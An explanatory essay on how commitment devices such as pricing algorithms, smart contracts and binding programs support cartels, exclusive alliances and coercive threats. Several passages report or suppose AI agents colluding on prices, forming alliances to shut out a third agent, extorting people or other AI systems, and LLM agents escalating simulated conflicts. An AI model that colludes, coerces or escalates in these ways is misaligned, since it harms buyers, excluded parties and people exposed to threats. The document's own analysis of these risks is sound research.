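Under competition, both sellers charge 1 and earn 1. If they colluded, both would charge 1.5 and earn 1.5. But if one seller then cut its price to 1.25, it would sell 1.25 units and earn 1.5625. If the rival has promised to match any cut, the rival also drops to 1.25. The first seller then sells only 1 unit and earns 1.25, so it does better by keeping its price at 1.5. Customers who ask the rival to match the lower price also inform it of the cut.

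A most-favoured-customer clause discourages the seller that offers it from cutting its price. Suppose a seller has sold 100 units at $10 and could sell another 20 at $8. The extra sales would bring in $160, but refunding $2 to each earlier buyer would cost $200. So the seller keeps its price at $10, and its rivals have less reason to fear a price war.

Whether sellers want to offer such a clause depends on which buyers it covers. Cooper (1986) found that a clause covering past buyers may raise every seller's profit even if only one seller offers it. *Equilibrium Incentives for Most-Favored Customer Clauses in Oligopolistic Industry* examines clauses that cover only buyers in the same period and finds that a firm can do best by not adopting one, whatever its rivals do.

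In laboratory markets run by Deck and Wilson, which Brown and MacKay cite, people who used automated price matching earned more than people who set their prices by hand. This doesn't show how much price-matching guarantees raise prices in shops, where a firm might also offer one because its prices are already low and it wants customers to know.

Price matching also doesn't determine that the sellers will settle on the high price. If both sellers only match each other, any price they share satisfies both promises. This circularity led Kalai and colleagues to base promises on wording instead of moves. Brown and MacKay find that mutual price matching is not an equilibrium if the sellers must expect the least profitable of these prices.

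### Pricing algorithms that bind their owners

An online shop's pricing algorithm can in effect be a conditional commitment, though a less obvious one. It sets the shop's price by a rule, often one that responds to rivals' prices, and follows that rule until someone rewrites it. Brown and MacKay show that such commitments can lead to the full cartel price even if the sellers never communicate or punish each other.

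In their two-seller market, suppose both algorithms use the rule

own price = 1 + one third of the rival's price.

The only price that satisfies both rules is 1.5, the collusive price. Suppose one seller replaces its rule with a fixed price *p*. Its rival then charges 1 + *p*/3, so the first seller sells 2 − 2*p*/3 units and earns

*p* × (2 − 2*p*/3).

The seller's profit is highest when *p* is 1.5. If the seller cuts its price to 1.25, the rival lowers its own to about 1.42, and the seller earns 1.46 instead of 1.5. The rival's rule responds only to the current price and matches a third of any change, so it looks much less like a threat than the program that returns to competition when anyone departs from the plan. A regulator who read the code would find no agreement and no penalty for cheating.

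Similar rules can support many other prices, including some below the competitive level, but Brown and MacKay give two reasons to expect high prices. First, low prices require a seller to raise its price when its rival cuts, which is an odd way to compete. Second, in simulations where sellers experimented with their rules and kept the changes that raised profits, prices tended to end up above the competitive level. Brown and MacKay also show that competitive prices can't be an equilibrium if any seller's algorithm responds to a rival's price.

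A badly chosen rule can also raise prices without benefiting anyone. On Amazon, one bookseller's algorithm set its price at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round of updates raised the prices by about 27%, and the book was eventually listed at nearly $24 million.

One fast seller is enough to raise prices. Suppose the first seller in the example can change its price only once a week, while the second can respond immediately with its most profitable price. The first knows that a low price will bring a low price in return, so it charges 1.5. The second then charges 1.25. They earn 1.125 and 1.5625 respectively, compared with 1 each when they compete on equal terms. Each seller therefore has reason to avoid matching its rival's speed, even if that means becoming the slower one.

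Brown and MacKay found that, of the five biggest online retailers of allergy medicines, two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily and two changed them weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest, and the weekly ones about 30% more. This fits the model, although slower retailers might also charge more because their customers are more loyal. In a simulation fitted to the data, the algorithms raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and lowered consumer surplus by 4%, compared with all five retailers setting prices at the same time. These figures depend on the model, because nobody observed the same retailers without their algorithms.

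The effect can be much larger if the fast seller also commits itself for a long time. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) analyzes a market in which both sellers would charge 1 under competition and 2 under collusion. One seller has an algorithm that reacts instantly and never changes. The rival cares only about its profit in the current period, so it would never keep to an ordinary cartel agreement. The algorithm charges 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15, and otherwise undercuts the rival in whatever way is most profitable.

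| | Price of seller with algorithm | Price of rival | Profit of seller with algorithm | Profit of rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Collusion | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Coercion | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |

If the rival charges 2 instead of 2.15, the algorithm drops its price to 1.33 and the rival earns only 0.33. The rival's best alternative is to charge 1.14, which earns it 0.76, the same as charging 2.15, so it gains nothing by disobeying. The rival therefore charges more than it would in a cartel and gets almost none of the benefit. Buyers can be worse off than under full collusion.

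These prices require an extreme advantage. In the example, the rival's price exceeds the cartel level only if the algorithm can respond within roughly the first fifth of the period and stays in place almost indefinitely. The rival must also understand the rule, although Brown and MacKay show that a simpler rule can raise prices even against a rival that adjusts by trial and error and doesn't know the algorithm exists. They also cite Byrne and colleagues (2025), who studied a legal settlement that left one petrol retailer unable to observe and react to its rivals' prices quickly, and found that differences in speed raise prices. This supports part of the model but not the extreme case.

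These results make the second view more than a warning about cartels, because one seller with a fast algorithm can raise prices alone if its rival responds sensibly. Ordinary collusion, by contrast, requires every member to be patient, and the program cartel requires them all to adopt the same program.

### Smart contracts and shared records

A smart contract could also enforce the three-seller cartel if it had a reliable record of sales. Each member would deposit more than 400 in advance and lose the deposit if it sold more than 20 units.

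In *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts* (2019), Cong and He argue that blockchain can make markets more or less competitive. Buyers may avoid an unknown seller because they can't tell whether it will deliver. If a smart contract automatically refunds them when the goods don't arrive, the seller can compete without an established reputation, and buyers gain from the extra competition.

But the computers that maintain a blockchain have to share information to agree on what happened, and this may help sellers collude. If the three sellers maintain the record themselves, for example, they may learn about each other's sales. Cheating that would have stayed hidden for two rounds is then detected after one, and the patience needed to sustain the cartel falls from 0.76 to 0.57. Sellers with a δ of 0.65 would compete without the shared record but can run a cartel with it, even if no contract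 mentions output. Cong and He conclude that blockchains widen the range of possible market outcomes.

A cartel may be easier to hide on a private blockchain than on a public one. *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts* (Schrepel, 2019) distinguishes between collusion on the two types. Anyone can inspect a contract on a public blockchain, so a cartel there may expose its own terms to the authorities, while a private blockchain can restrict access to the cartel's members.

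Blockchains also show how commitment devices can be exploited when a lot of money depends on them. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) argue that research on cooperative AI often assumes a trustworthy mediator. On a blockchain, the party that decides the order in which transactions take effect can see them in advance. It can work out how a pending trade will move the price, buy just before it and sell just after, taking part of the trader's gain even though the trader's commitment holds.

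A mediator can also take bribes. Sun and colleagues note that it may risk little by doing so, because no single agent can prove that it cheated. In the sellers' cartel, a member that wants to sell 40 units could offer up to 400 to whoever reports its sales, in return for a false report of 20.

Mathematical proofs that a program ran as promised could prevent some of this fraud, but they were slow to produce when Sun and colleagues wrote. Proving that a neural network the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, had run correctly took 10 to 20 times as long as running it. Most devices instead relied on catching and penalizing anyone who broke a commitment. That works badly when the gain from a breach can far exceed the penalty. In April 2023, someone exploited such a gap and caused a loss of about $20 million.

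These weaknesses affect honest agreements as well as cartels, so they also count against the optimistic view. But parties to a lawful contract can go to court when the device fails, whereas a cartel that loses its deposits to a dishonest mediator has to reveal its collusion to sue for them.

### When members keep secrets from the cartel

A cartel contract also needs its members' consent, and private information can prevent them from agreeing on terms.

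Suppose that joining the cartel exposes only the third seller to a legal risk. The risk costs that seller either 100 or 700, with equal probability, and only that seller knows which. Joining raises the third seller's profit by 300 before this cost, so it gains 200 overall if the cost is 100 and loses 400 if the cost is 700. The other two sellers gain 600 between them if it joins.

The other two sellers can guarantee the third's consent by paying it 400, which leaves them 200. Or they can charge it a membership fee of 200, which it will pay only if its risk is small. The fee would bring their gain to 800, but the third seller accepts only half the time, so they would gain 400 on average, and they choose the fee. When the third seller refuses, all three go on competing, although a payment of 400 would have left the other two better off and the third no worse off. Buyers keep the benefit of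 that competition because the other two didn't know the third seller's risk.

Programs that read each other make a cartel of ten as stable as a cartel of three, but Mailath and Postlewaite's result suggests that a cartel may become harder to negotiate as the number of members grows.

Economists have found related limits in richer models. Cramton and Palfrey (1995) showed that two firms with private costs may be unable to agree on the plan that maximizes their joint profit. Laffont and Martimort looked for rules that an auctioneer, regulator or other rule-setter could impose so that no side agreement among the participants improves on acting separately. Private information helps the rule-setter, because colluders who might lie to the auctioneer might also lie to each other.

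But secrets don't always weaken a cartel. *Equilibrium Rejection of a Mechanism* (Celik and Peters, 2011) gives an example in which a cartel benefits from a contract that one firm sometimes refuses. With the paper's prices and quantities multiplied by 100, the market price is 100 minus total output. Firm 1's cost is 70 per unit. Firm 2's is either 65 or 100, with equal probability, and only firm 2 knows which. At a cost of 100, firm 2 can't sell anything profitably.

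A third party proposes that firm 1 produce nothing, while firm 2 sells 17.5 units and pays firm 1 69.4. If firm 2's unit cost is 65, it accepts and keeps about 237. If its unit cost is 100, it refuses, because it would have to produce at a loss. Firm 1 learns from the refusal that it has the market to itself, so it sells 15 units and earns 225. In both cases, the lower-cost firm acts as a monopolist and the two firms earn the highest joint profit available.

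The table shows what firm 1 earns.

| | Firm 2's cost is 65 | Firm 2's cost is 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, firm 2's cost secret | 78.1 | 216.8 | 147.4 |
| Competition, firm 2's cost known | 69.4 | 225.0 | 147.2 |
| Proposed contract | 69.4 | 225.0 | 147.2 |

Firm 1 would rather compete without knowing its rival's cost, but it can't get that by vetoing the contract. The firms accept or refuse at the same time and then learn each other's decision, so firm 2's decision reveals its cost even if firm 1 refuses. Firm 1 would then compete knowing the cost and earn, on average, exactly what it earns under the contract. Knowing the cost hurts firm 1 because firm 2 knows that firm 1 knows it. When both know that firm 2's cost is low, firm 2 sells more and firm 1 sells less.

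The third party can push firm 1's profit slightly lower with a contract that makes firm 2 reveal only part of its information. Celik and Peters prove that no contract can push it below 146.9. The cartel's total profit averages about 266, so the veto still protects firm 1 well. But it doesn't protect the buyers, who face a monopolist whether firm 2 accepts or refuses.

AI agents may also overcome the problem of secrets more easily than human managers. With the conditional devices that DiGiovanni and Clifton describe, a seller could reveal its costs or legal risks only to rivals already bound to the cartel plan. If the third seller in the earlier example could prove that its risk was 700, the other two would pay it the 400 and the cartel would form.

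How well a veto protects a seller also depends on what the other sellers can do after it refuses. Celik and Peters assume that the firms then compete as usual. They contrast this with a model by Myerson (1991), in which a contract can require the firms that accepted it to flood the market if another firm refuses. A firm that refuses then earns nothing, so it will accept almost any terms. Celik and Peters rule out such threats as not credible, but a program that nobody can switch off would make them credible.

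If the first two sellers bind themselves in this way, the third will join without any payment, even when its risk is 700. It nets 500 inside the cartel and earns nothing outside it. The other two must be confident that it will give in, because if it refuses, their programs will flood the market and each will lose the 900 it would have earned by competing.

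## How exclusive blocs form and what holds them together

How well a seller does after refusing to join a cartel, or leaving one, depends on what the other sellers do next. But most early theories of coalitions assumed that a group's earnings don't depend on how everyone else is organized, as Bloch (1996) explains in *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division*. That assumption suits agents dividing a fixed prize, but not cartels, fishing agreements or clubs of firms that share technology, which all change outsiders' payoffs.

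### What happens when a member leaves

Suppose one of the three sellers in the earlier market openly leaves the cartel, and the other two stay together and act as a single seller. The market then has in effect two sellers, and each sells 40 units at a price of 40. The leaver earns 1,600, and the other two share 1,600.

| Arrangement | Profit of each cartel member | Profit of each seller outside |
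|---|---|---|
| All three in the cartel | 1,200 | – |
| Two in the cartel, one outside | 800 | 1,600 |
| No cartel | – | 900 |

A seller that leaves therefore gains 400 if the other two stay together and loses 300 if they split up. The other two would each earn 900 apart and 800 together, so they will split up. Each member can work this out in advance, so nobody leaves. The threat to dissolve the cartel is credible without any commitment device, but it doesn't stop a member from secretly selling 40 while the others believe it is selling 20.

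Economists often call the exit rule "gamma" if the remaining members split up when one leaves, and "delta" if they stay together. The names come from Hart and Kurz's *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions* (1983), which developed several tests of whether a set of coalitions is stable.

The gamma rule can also protect cooperation that harms nobody. In the three-player public goods game from the contract experiments, where contributions grow by half, each player gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if none do. If only two contribute, they get 1 each and the free-rider gets 2. Under the delta rule, a player gains 0.5 by leaving because the other two keep contributing. Under the gamma rule they stop, so the player who leaves loses 0.5. The other two lose nothing by stopping, because they get 1 each either way. A ban on such exit clauses would therefore weaken this agreement as well as the cartel.

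But the threat becomes less credible when the remaining members still have a lot to gain from cooperating. If contributions doubled instead of growing by half, each player would get 2 when all contributed. Two contributors would get 1.33 each, so they would go on contributing after the third left, and the free-rider would get 2.33, more than the 2 it would get by contributing. The players can no longer credibly threaten to stop providing the public good, so it is harder to protect even though it is more productive.

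The same problem arises in larger cartels. In a full cartel of six sellers, each earns 600. If one leaves, the other five earn 320 each by staying together and 294 each by competing, so they stay together and the leaver earns 1,600. A binding exit clause would solve this. The cartel program from the previous section has one, because it returns to competition whenever any seller runs a different program. With ten sellers, the clause works only if they can't rewrite their programs after one leaves. Otherwise, the remaining nine would form a new cartel and earn 178 each instead of 119.

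### How large a bloc has to be

Members of a cartel that covers only part of a market can earn less than they would by competing. *Losses from Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1980) showed this for firms that merge, and the same calculation applies to a cartel that acts as one firm. The table shows the results for a market with five sellers and the same demand as before.

| Sellers in the bloc | Price | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
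|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | – | 400 |
| 2 | 24 | 288 | 576 |
| 3 | 30 | 300 | 900 |
| 4 | 40 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 60 | 720 | – |

The bloc loses because outsiders sell more when it sells less. When all five compete, each sells 20, and any two together earn 800. If the other three kept selling 20 each, the two could cut their joint output from 40 to 30 and earn 900. But the outsiders respond to the higher price by selling 24 each. The two then do best by selling 24 between them, and their joint profit falls to 576.

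Salant and colleagues proved that, in a market like this one, a bloc always loses money if it includes fewer than 80% of the sellers. A bloc of four sellers out of five breaks even, and in a market of any other size, a bloc needs a larger share to do so. In a sufficiently large market, even a bloc of 98% loses money. These results assume that every unit costs the same to make and merging saves nothing. Savings could make a smaller bloc profitable.

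The results also assume that the bloc can't commit to its output. Salant and colleagues note that a bloc never loses by merging if it chooses its output first and takes the outsiders' response into account, because it could always sell what its members sold before. Suppose two of the five sellers commit to selling a total of 60. The other three then cut their output from 20 to 15 each, and the price falls from 20 to 15. Each member of the pair earns 450 instead of 400, while each outsider's profit falls from 400 to 225. Commitment makes this small bloc profitable by taking sales from rivals, and buyers benefit from the lower price.

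When a bloc restricts its output instead, outsiders gain more than members, so every seller would like the others to form the cartel without it. In Bloch's model of this problem, one seller proposes a group, which forms if everyone in it agrees. A seller that rejects the proposal makes the next one. Once a group has formed, its members can't leave or admit anyone else, and the remaining sellers continue negotiating without them. A seller can also form a group of one, which commits it to staying out of any cartel.

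In a market with six sellers, the first seller commits to staying out. The other five would earn 294 each if they all competed, so they form a cartel and earn 320 each. In general, if there are *n* sellers, the cartel has as many members as the first whole number above

(2*n* + 3 − √(4*n* + 5))/2.

If the formula gives a whole number, a cartel of that size is also possible. With five sellers, for example, it gives 4, so the cartel can have four or five members.

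| Sellers | Profit of each if all compete | Size of cartel | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 900 | 3 | 1,200 | – |
| 4 | 576 | 4 | 900 | – |
| 6 | 294 | 5 | 320 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 119 | 9 | 178 | 1,600 |
| 20 | 33 | 17 | 34 | 576 |

The ability to commit makes the cartel slightly smaller because the first sellers to move commit to staying out. This helps buyers only a little. With ten sellers, the price is 40 when nine collude, compared with 60 under a full cartel and about 11 under competition.

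The exact sizes depend on the procedure. In *Sequential Formation of Coalitions through Bilateral Agreements*, Porteiro, Pérez-Castrillo and Macho-Stadler model groups that form through a series of two-party agreements, and find that all the sellers end up in a single cartel if there are enough of them and they are patient enough. Kóczy (2009), in *Sequential coalition formation and the core in the presence of externalities*, found that Bloch's model can conflict with standard ideas of when a coalition is stable, and proposed a modified version. Bloch points out that the order of moves gives some sellers an advantage, and that his model fixes in advance how members share their profits. Sellers that could bargain over shares might pay the outsider to join.

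### Who may join

A cartel has little reason to refuse a seller that is already in the market. If a fourth seller enters the market alongside the three-member cartel, the members earn 900 each by admitting it and 533 each by leaving it outside. They would earn more still if they could keep the newcomer out of the market.

Firms that share something useful have the opposite incentive. Yi (1998), in *Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains*, studied firms that lower their costs by pooling assets, such as research or a payment network, but still compete for customers. AI agents might pool data in the same way. A new member gains access to the whole pool, while each existing member gains access to only one more firm's assets, so the newcomer's costs fall more and it becomes a stronger competitor.

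One of Yi's examples has four firms. Let the price be 10 minus total output, and let each firm's cost per unit be 4 minus the number of firms in its group.

| Groups | Price | Profit of each firm in the largest group | Profit of the excluded firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate firms | 4.40 | 1.96 | – |
| Three together, one excluded | 3.20 | 4.84 | 0.04 |
| All four together | 2.00 | 4.00 | – |

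Three firms that have already formed a group will refuse to admit the fourth, because admitting it would lower each member's profit from 4.84 to 4. Buyers still pay less than they would if the firms shared nothing, but more than if all four shared. Exclusion leaves the sum of profits and consumer surplus 21.5% below its highest possible level.

Yi compared two membership rules. Under open membership, any firm may join any group, and all the firms end up in one group because a firm always gains by moving to a group at least as large as its own. Under exclusive membership, a group forms only if everyone in it agrees, so each member can veto who joins. Bloch (1995), in *Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies*, found that exclusive membership leads to unequal and inefficient groups. With the costs used here, about three quarters of the firms form one group and the rest form another.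 For example, 13 firms split into groups of 10 and 3.

The number of groups depends on how quickly the benefits of sharing shrink as a group grows. If each new member lowers costs by more than the one before, a single group can include everyone, even when its members may refuse newcomers. If the benefits shrink quickly, firms form more groups. In one of Yi's examples, where a firm's unit cost is 1 divided by the size of its group, an industry of 8 to 36 firms forms three groups and an industry of 37 to 684 firms forms four.

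An excluded firm could offer to pay for membership, but Yi shows that this doesn't always work. In the four-firm example, the excluded firm would gain 3.96 by joining and the others would lose 2.52 in total, so they could agree on a fee. Suppose instead that there are six firms, the price is 26 minus total output, and each firm's unit cost is 6 minus the size of its group. If a group of five admits the sixth firm, the five lose about 16.8 in total and the sixth gains only 13.8. The firms' combined profit falls because the newcomer's lower costs increase competition and reduce the price. Buyers would benefit from the lower price, but they aren't party to the negotiation.

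Real disputes are harder to judge. Dean Witter, which issued the Discover card, complained that Visa had harmed it by refusing it membership. Visa replied that its rules protected its members' past investments and that admitting Dean Witter would weaken competition between the two card networks. Yi's model can't address either argument, because it takes the firms' investments as given and assumes that members of a joint venture don't use it to collude on prices. He acknowledges that open membership could discourage early members from investing if latecomers can benefit from their investments, and notes that a joining fee could compensate the early members.

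Open membership also may not bring all firms together if they differ enough. *Stable coalition structures with open membership and asymmetric firms* (Belleflamme, 1998) analyzes firms that benefit from sharing to different degrees. Suppose four firms' unit costs fall by 1, 3, 5 and 6 respectively for each extra member of their group. The last three firms form a group, but the first stays out even though it may join, because its membership would lower its rivals' costs more than its own. If the second firm's benefit is 2 instead of 3, no arrangement is stable because some firm always wants to move.

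Membership vetoes can help even when a group benefits outsiders. Finus and Rundshagen (2009), in *Membership Rules and Stability of Coalition Structures in Positive Externality Games*, found that agreements in such cases are easier to sustain under exclusive membership than under open membership, and easier still when more players must agree before a group can form. This may be because a member that leaves one group can't simply join another. Yi (1998), in *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers*, similarly found that when research greatly benefits firms outside the group, exclusive membership leads to more research than open membership. But the best outcome, a single group of all the firms, is rare under either rule because firms prefer to free-ride.

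A membership veto is therefore most harmful when a bloc makes its members stronger competitors and outsiders want to join. It matters less when outsiders benefit from the bloc without joining, since the problem is then persuading them to contribute.

### Contracts that keep a rival out

A seller can also build a bloc with its customers. Aghion and Bolton showed in 1987 that a seller and a buyer can use a penalty for breach of contract to take money from a rival seller that hasn't entered the market yet.

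Suppose a buyer values one unit of a product at 100 and the existing seller can make it for 50. A rival may arrive later, with a cost equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Without a contract, a rival with a cost below 50 wins the sale at a price of 50. Otherwise, the existing seller charges 100. The buyer and the existing seller each expect to gain 25.

Now suppose they sign a contract that sets a price of 75 and a penalty of 50 if the buyer goes elsewhere. A rival must lower its price to 25 to win the sale, because the buyer would also have to pay the penalty. Either way, the buyer pays 75 and gains 25, as much as it expected without the contract. The seller earns 25 if it makes the sale and 50 from the penalty if it doesn't. Its expected profit is 31.25, which is 6.25 more than without the contract. The contract keeps out rivals with costs between 25 and 50, even though they could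 make the product for less than the existing seller, and the rival's expected profit falls by about 9.4.

The contract gives the buyer and seller a reason to renegotiate later. If a rival with a cost of 40 appeared, they could cut the penalty to 30. The rival could then sell at 45 and earn 5, the seller would collect 30 instead of earning 25, and the buyer would still pay 75. Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, found that the possibility of renegotiation eliminates the exclusion in Aghion and Bolton's model. But exclusion can return if investment is also possible. A smart contract that nobody can amend would rule out renegotiation, so the penalty would keep out the more efficient rival, as in the original model.

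High penalties are less attractive to a seller and buyer who want rivals to enter. *Efficient Exclusion* (2010) considers a market with many potential rivals that must spend money to enter. A penalty that takes too much of a rival's profit makes entry less likely, so the buyer and seller can expect to collect less.

Exclusion can be cheaper when there are several buyers. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley made this argument in 1991, and Segal and Whinston later refined it. Suppose the existing seller earns 6 from each of three buyers, and each buyer would gain 8 if a cheaper rival entered. The rival needs at least two customers to cover its costs, so to keep it out, the seller needs two buyers to promise to buy only from it. The seller can pay them 8 each, spending 16 to protect earnings of 18. The third buyer also misses out on a gain of 8 but receives no payment.

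The seller can do even better by approaching the buyers one at a time. If the first buyer refuses, the seller can still afford to pay the other two 8 each, so the first buyer can't prevent the exclusion and signs for almost nothing. The seller then needs only one of the remaining two. The second buyer knows that the seller would pay the third buyer 8 if necessary, so it also signs for almost nothing.

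Each buyer may refuse its contract, but this right is worth little because the seller can get another buyer's signature instead. If a single agent negotiated for all three buyers, it would demand at least 24, more than the 18 that excluding the rival is worth to the seller, so the rival would enter. Like a cartel, this bloc of buyers would protect its members by bargaining as one, but it would lead to lower prices.

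### Learning agents that form alliances

AI agents can learn to form exclusive alliances if they can make binding contracts. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning in games where one player can gain only if others lose. Such a game leaves no room for cooperation between two players, but when there are three, two can cooperate against the third. Each of the two may be tempted to betray the other or fear being betrayed, which Hughes and colleagues call an alliance dilemma.

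An initial test of how common such dilemmas are used 1,000 random games with three players and two actions each. In 54% of the games, at least one way of fixing one player's strategy left the other two in a social dilemma.

In one simple game of this kind, three players each choose one of two actions. If one player chooses differently from the other two, it loses and they share a prize of 1. If all three choose the same action, they share the prize equally. When one player always makes the same choice, the other two do best by both choosing the opposite, which gives them a half each. But if only one of them switches, it gets nothing. Learning agents that adjusted their behaviour step by step ended up copying the fixed player and getting a third each, unless they started with the best strategy.

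The main experiment used a game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips. On its turn, a player either gives one of its chips to another player or discards it. The player with the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, and players that tie for first share it. If everyone always discards, all three tie and get a third each. A player that gives away a chip without getting one back only helps a rival. But two players that exchange chips both finish ahead of the third and get a half each.

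Without contracts, the learning agents quickly stopped giving and settled for the three-way tie. The researchers then replaced one agent with a program that copied what another agent did. That agent learned to give chips to the program, and the two tied for first place. The agents could learn to trade when a partner was certain to reciprocate, but they didn't develop this trust on their own.

Hughes and colleagues then let agents propose contracts at every step. Each proposal named a partner and an action for each of the two agents. If two agents proposed the same contract, both had to carry it out. When two of the three agents could sign contracts, they learned to exchange chips and consistently shared the prize, leaving the third with nothing. When all three could sign, they competed for partners and the rewards became much less predictable. As training went on, they discarded fewer chips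 and signed more contracts. Across 50 games played after training, agents that signed more contracts to exchange chips tended to finish with more chips.

The researchers also tried contracts that an agent could break. An agent that didn't keep its promise within six steps lost 1 point, as much as the whole prize. Learning was harder with these contracts because the agents acted almost at random early in training and often broke their promises, so they learned to avoid signing anything. The researchers solved this by making the agents propose random contracts at least half the time during training. The agents first learned to sign contracts in which both discarded their chips, and later learned to exchange chips. They gave fewer chips than under contracts that forced them to comply, probably because they didn't always keep their promises.

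Hughes and colleagues compare the exchange of chips to economic activity, and very cautiously suggest that contracts stimulate it. But the prize in Gifting is always 1, so trade doesn't increase the group's total payoff. If all three agents exchanged chips equally, they would tie again. When two agents ally successfully, each one's share rises from a third to a half and the outsider loses its third, so every successful alliance in this game is collusive by the payoff definition.

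The game is very simple, and its rules enforce the contracts perfectly or punish every breach. Still, in the two versions with forced compliance, it mattered who could sign contracts. All three agents had a chance of joining the winning pair when all could sign, but an agent that couldn't sign was always left out.

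## How the power to commit leads to threats and conflict

Cartels and blocs at least benefit their members. On the third view, the power to commit can hurt even the agents that have it, because they can use it to make demands as well as promises.

### A demand for 7 units out of 10

Suppose two agents can share 10 units if they agree on a division, and get nothing if they don't. Without commitments, they split the units equally. But each can first bind itself to accept no less than 7. If only one does so, the other does best by taking the remaining 3. If both do, their demands add up to 14, so neither gets anything.

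| | Second agent commits to 7 | Second agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| First agent commits to 7 | 0, 0 | 7, 3 |
| First agent waits | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |

This game has the same structure as Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. It has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one agent commits and the other gives way. In the third, each agent commits with 40% probability. An agent then gets 4.2 on average whether it commits or waits, so neither can gain by changing its plan. The agents clash 16% of the time, and each gets less on average than the 5 it would get if neither could commit.

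Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* is the classic source for the argument that a bargainer can gain by giving up its freedom to back down. Bargainers that have done this cannot easily change course, so a clash of commitments is harder to resolve than a deadlock caused by vetoes, where a veto holder can still change its mind.

### The race to commit first

A commitment to 7 pays off only if the other agent learns of it before making its own. Let *q* be the probability that the other agent commits before the news arrives, and let *r* be the probability that it will commit first if this agent waits. Committing now earns 7(1 − *q*) on average, while waiting earns 3*r* + 5(1 − *r*). Committing now is therefore better if

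7*q* < 2 + 2*r*.

If the other agent will either commit before the news arrives or not at all, *r* equals *q*, and committing is worth up to a 40% risk of a clash. If the other agent is certain to commit eventually, *r* is 1, and the acceptable risk rises to 57%. An agent can also reduce *q* by committing before the other is ready. The other agent has the same incentive, so both commit earlier and earlier.

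Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this race could lead AI systems to commit before they have thought carefully. His argument applies to agents that care only about the expected consequences of their actions. Such agents make threats when they expect the target to give in, and they give in to credible threats. They would all benefit from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing sooner.

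In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. Suppose they are dividing 10 units, and the second agent has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution gives each agent 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first agent 6⅔ and the second 3⅓. If each insists on the rule that favours it, the first demands 6⅔ and the second demands 5, which adds up to 11⅔. Each then sees the other as a bully, and they end up at war.

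One objection is that capable agents would foresee this, but Kokotajlo replies that the race pushes them to commit before they have worked it out. Another objection is that people rarely carry out threats when doing so would harm themselves. But an AI system might bind itself simply by changing its code. It may also be harder to retaliate against, or have less reason to protect its reputation. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

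An agent can also discourage excessive demands by accepting them only some of the time. If it considers 5 units fair, it can accept a demand for 7 units 70% of the time. The other agent then gets 4.9 on average, less than if it had asked for 5. This works only if the other agent knows the policy before it commits. Agents that disagree about what is fair would still clash, but less often. An agent that considers 5 fair could accept a demand for 6⅔ just under 75% of the time, instead of always going to war over it.

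### Threats, mistakes and chain reactions

Commitment also makes extortion easier. Suppose one agent can make another lose 6 units by losing 1 unit itself, and it demands 4 units to refrain. Without commitment, the target can ignore the threat, because the first agent would lose by carrying it out. If a program will carry out the threat automatically, the target does better to hand over the 4 units. But if the target has already bound itself never to give in, and the first agent knows this, the first agent has no reason to make the threat. If both bind themselves without knowing about the other's commitment, the threat is carried out, and the target loses 6 units and the first agent loses 1.

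Hammond and colleagues expect such threats against people, for example to reveal private information, and against other AI systems, for example to hack them and limit their resources. They warn that coercion with AI-controlled weapons could become more common if threats can be tied to complicated sets of demands. They also note that commitments can protect against threats. A state that refuses to negotiate with terrorists may lose some lives at first but save more later.

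There is little direct evidence on how AI agents would use the power to commit. Hammond and colleagues describe experiments by Rivera and colleagues in which LLM agents controlled eight nations. All five models tested escalated conflicts to some degree, even when they started from a neutral scenario and had peaceful options. These results suggest that the models were prone to conflict, but they don't show that commitment devices would make conflict worse. The experiments also date from 2024, and much more capable models have since appeared.

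A commitment can be dangerous even if the agent makes it only to deter an attack. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. Such a threat is more credible if nobody can stop it, but then nobody can correct a mistake. An automatic system with a 1% chance of a false alarm each year has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in 50 years.

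Human supervision may not prevent such mistakes. In 2003, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane during the invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

Hammond and colleagues also warn that commitments triggered by a few agents could cascade through a network. Suppose ten fishing fleets share a quota. The second fleet has committed to abandon it if one other fleet does, the third if two others do, and so on. If a faulty catch report leads the first fleet to abandon the quota, the other nine follow. But if the second fleet had waited for two others to leave, none would have followed. Checking each commitment separately may therefore not reveal the danger.

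### A model of AI bargaining

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between AI systems, published a general model of these problems in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026). In the model, two agents, Alice and Bob, bargain over a contested resource, such as computing power or the terms of a legal settlement. Each uses a program that can respond to the other's program. The model has two phases, before and after T, the moment when both agents first know which program the other has committed to.

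Before T, each agent can do three things:

- **Commit:** An agent can choose its program or restrict which programs it may choose later. For example, it can rule out ever accepting less than half.
- **Control information:** It can open or close the channels through which it learns of the other's commitments.
- **Prepare:** It can think about strategy or develop better ways to commit.

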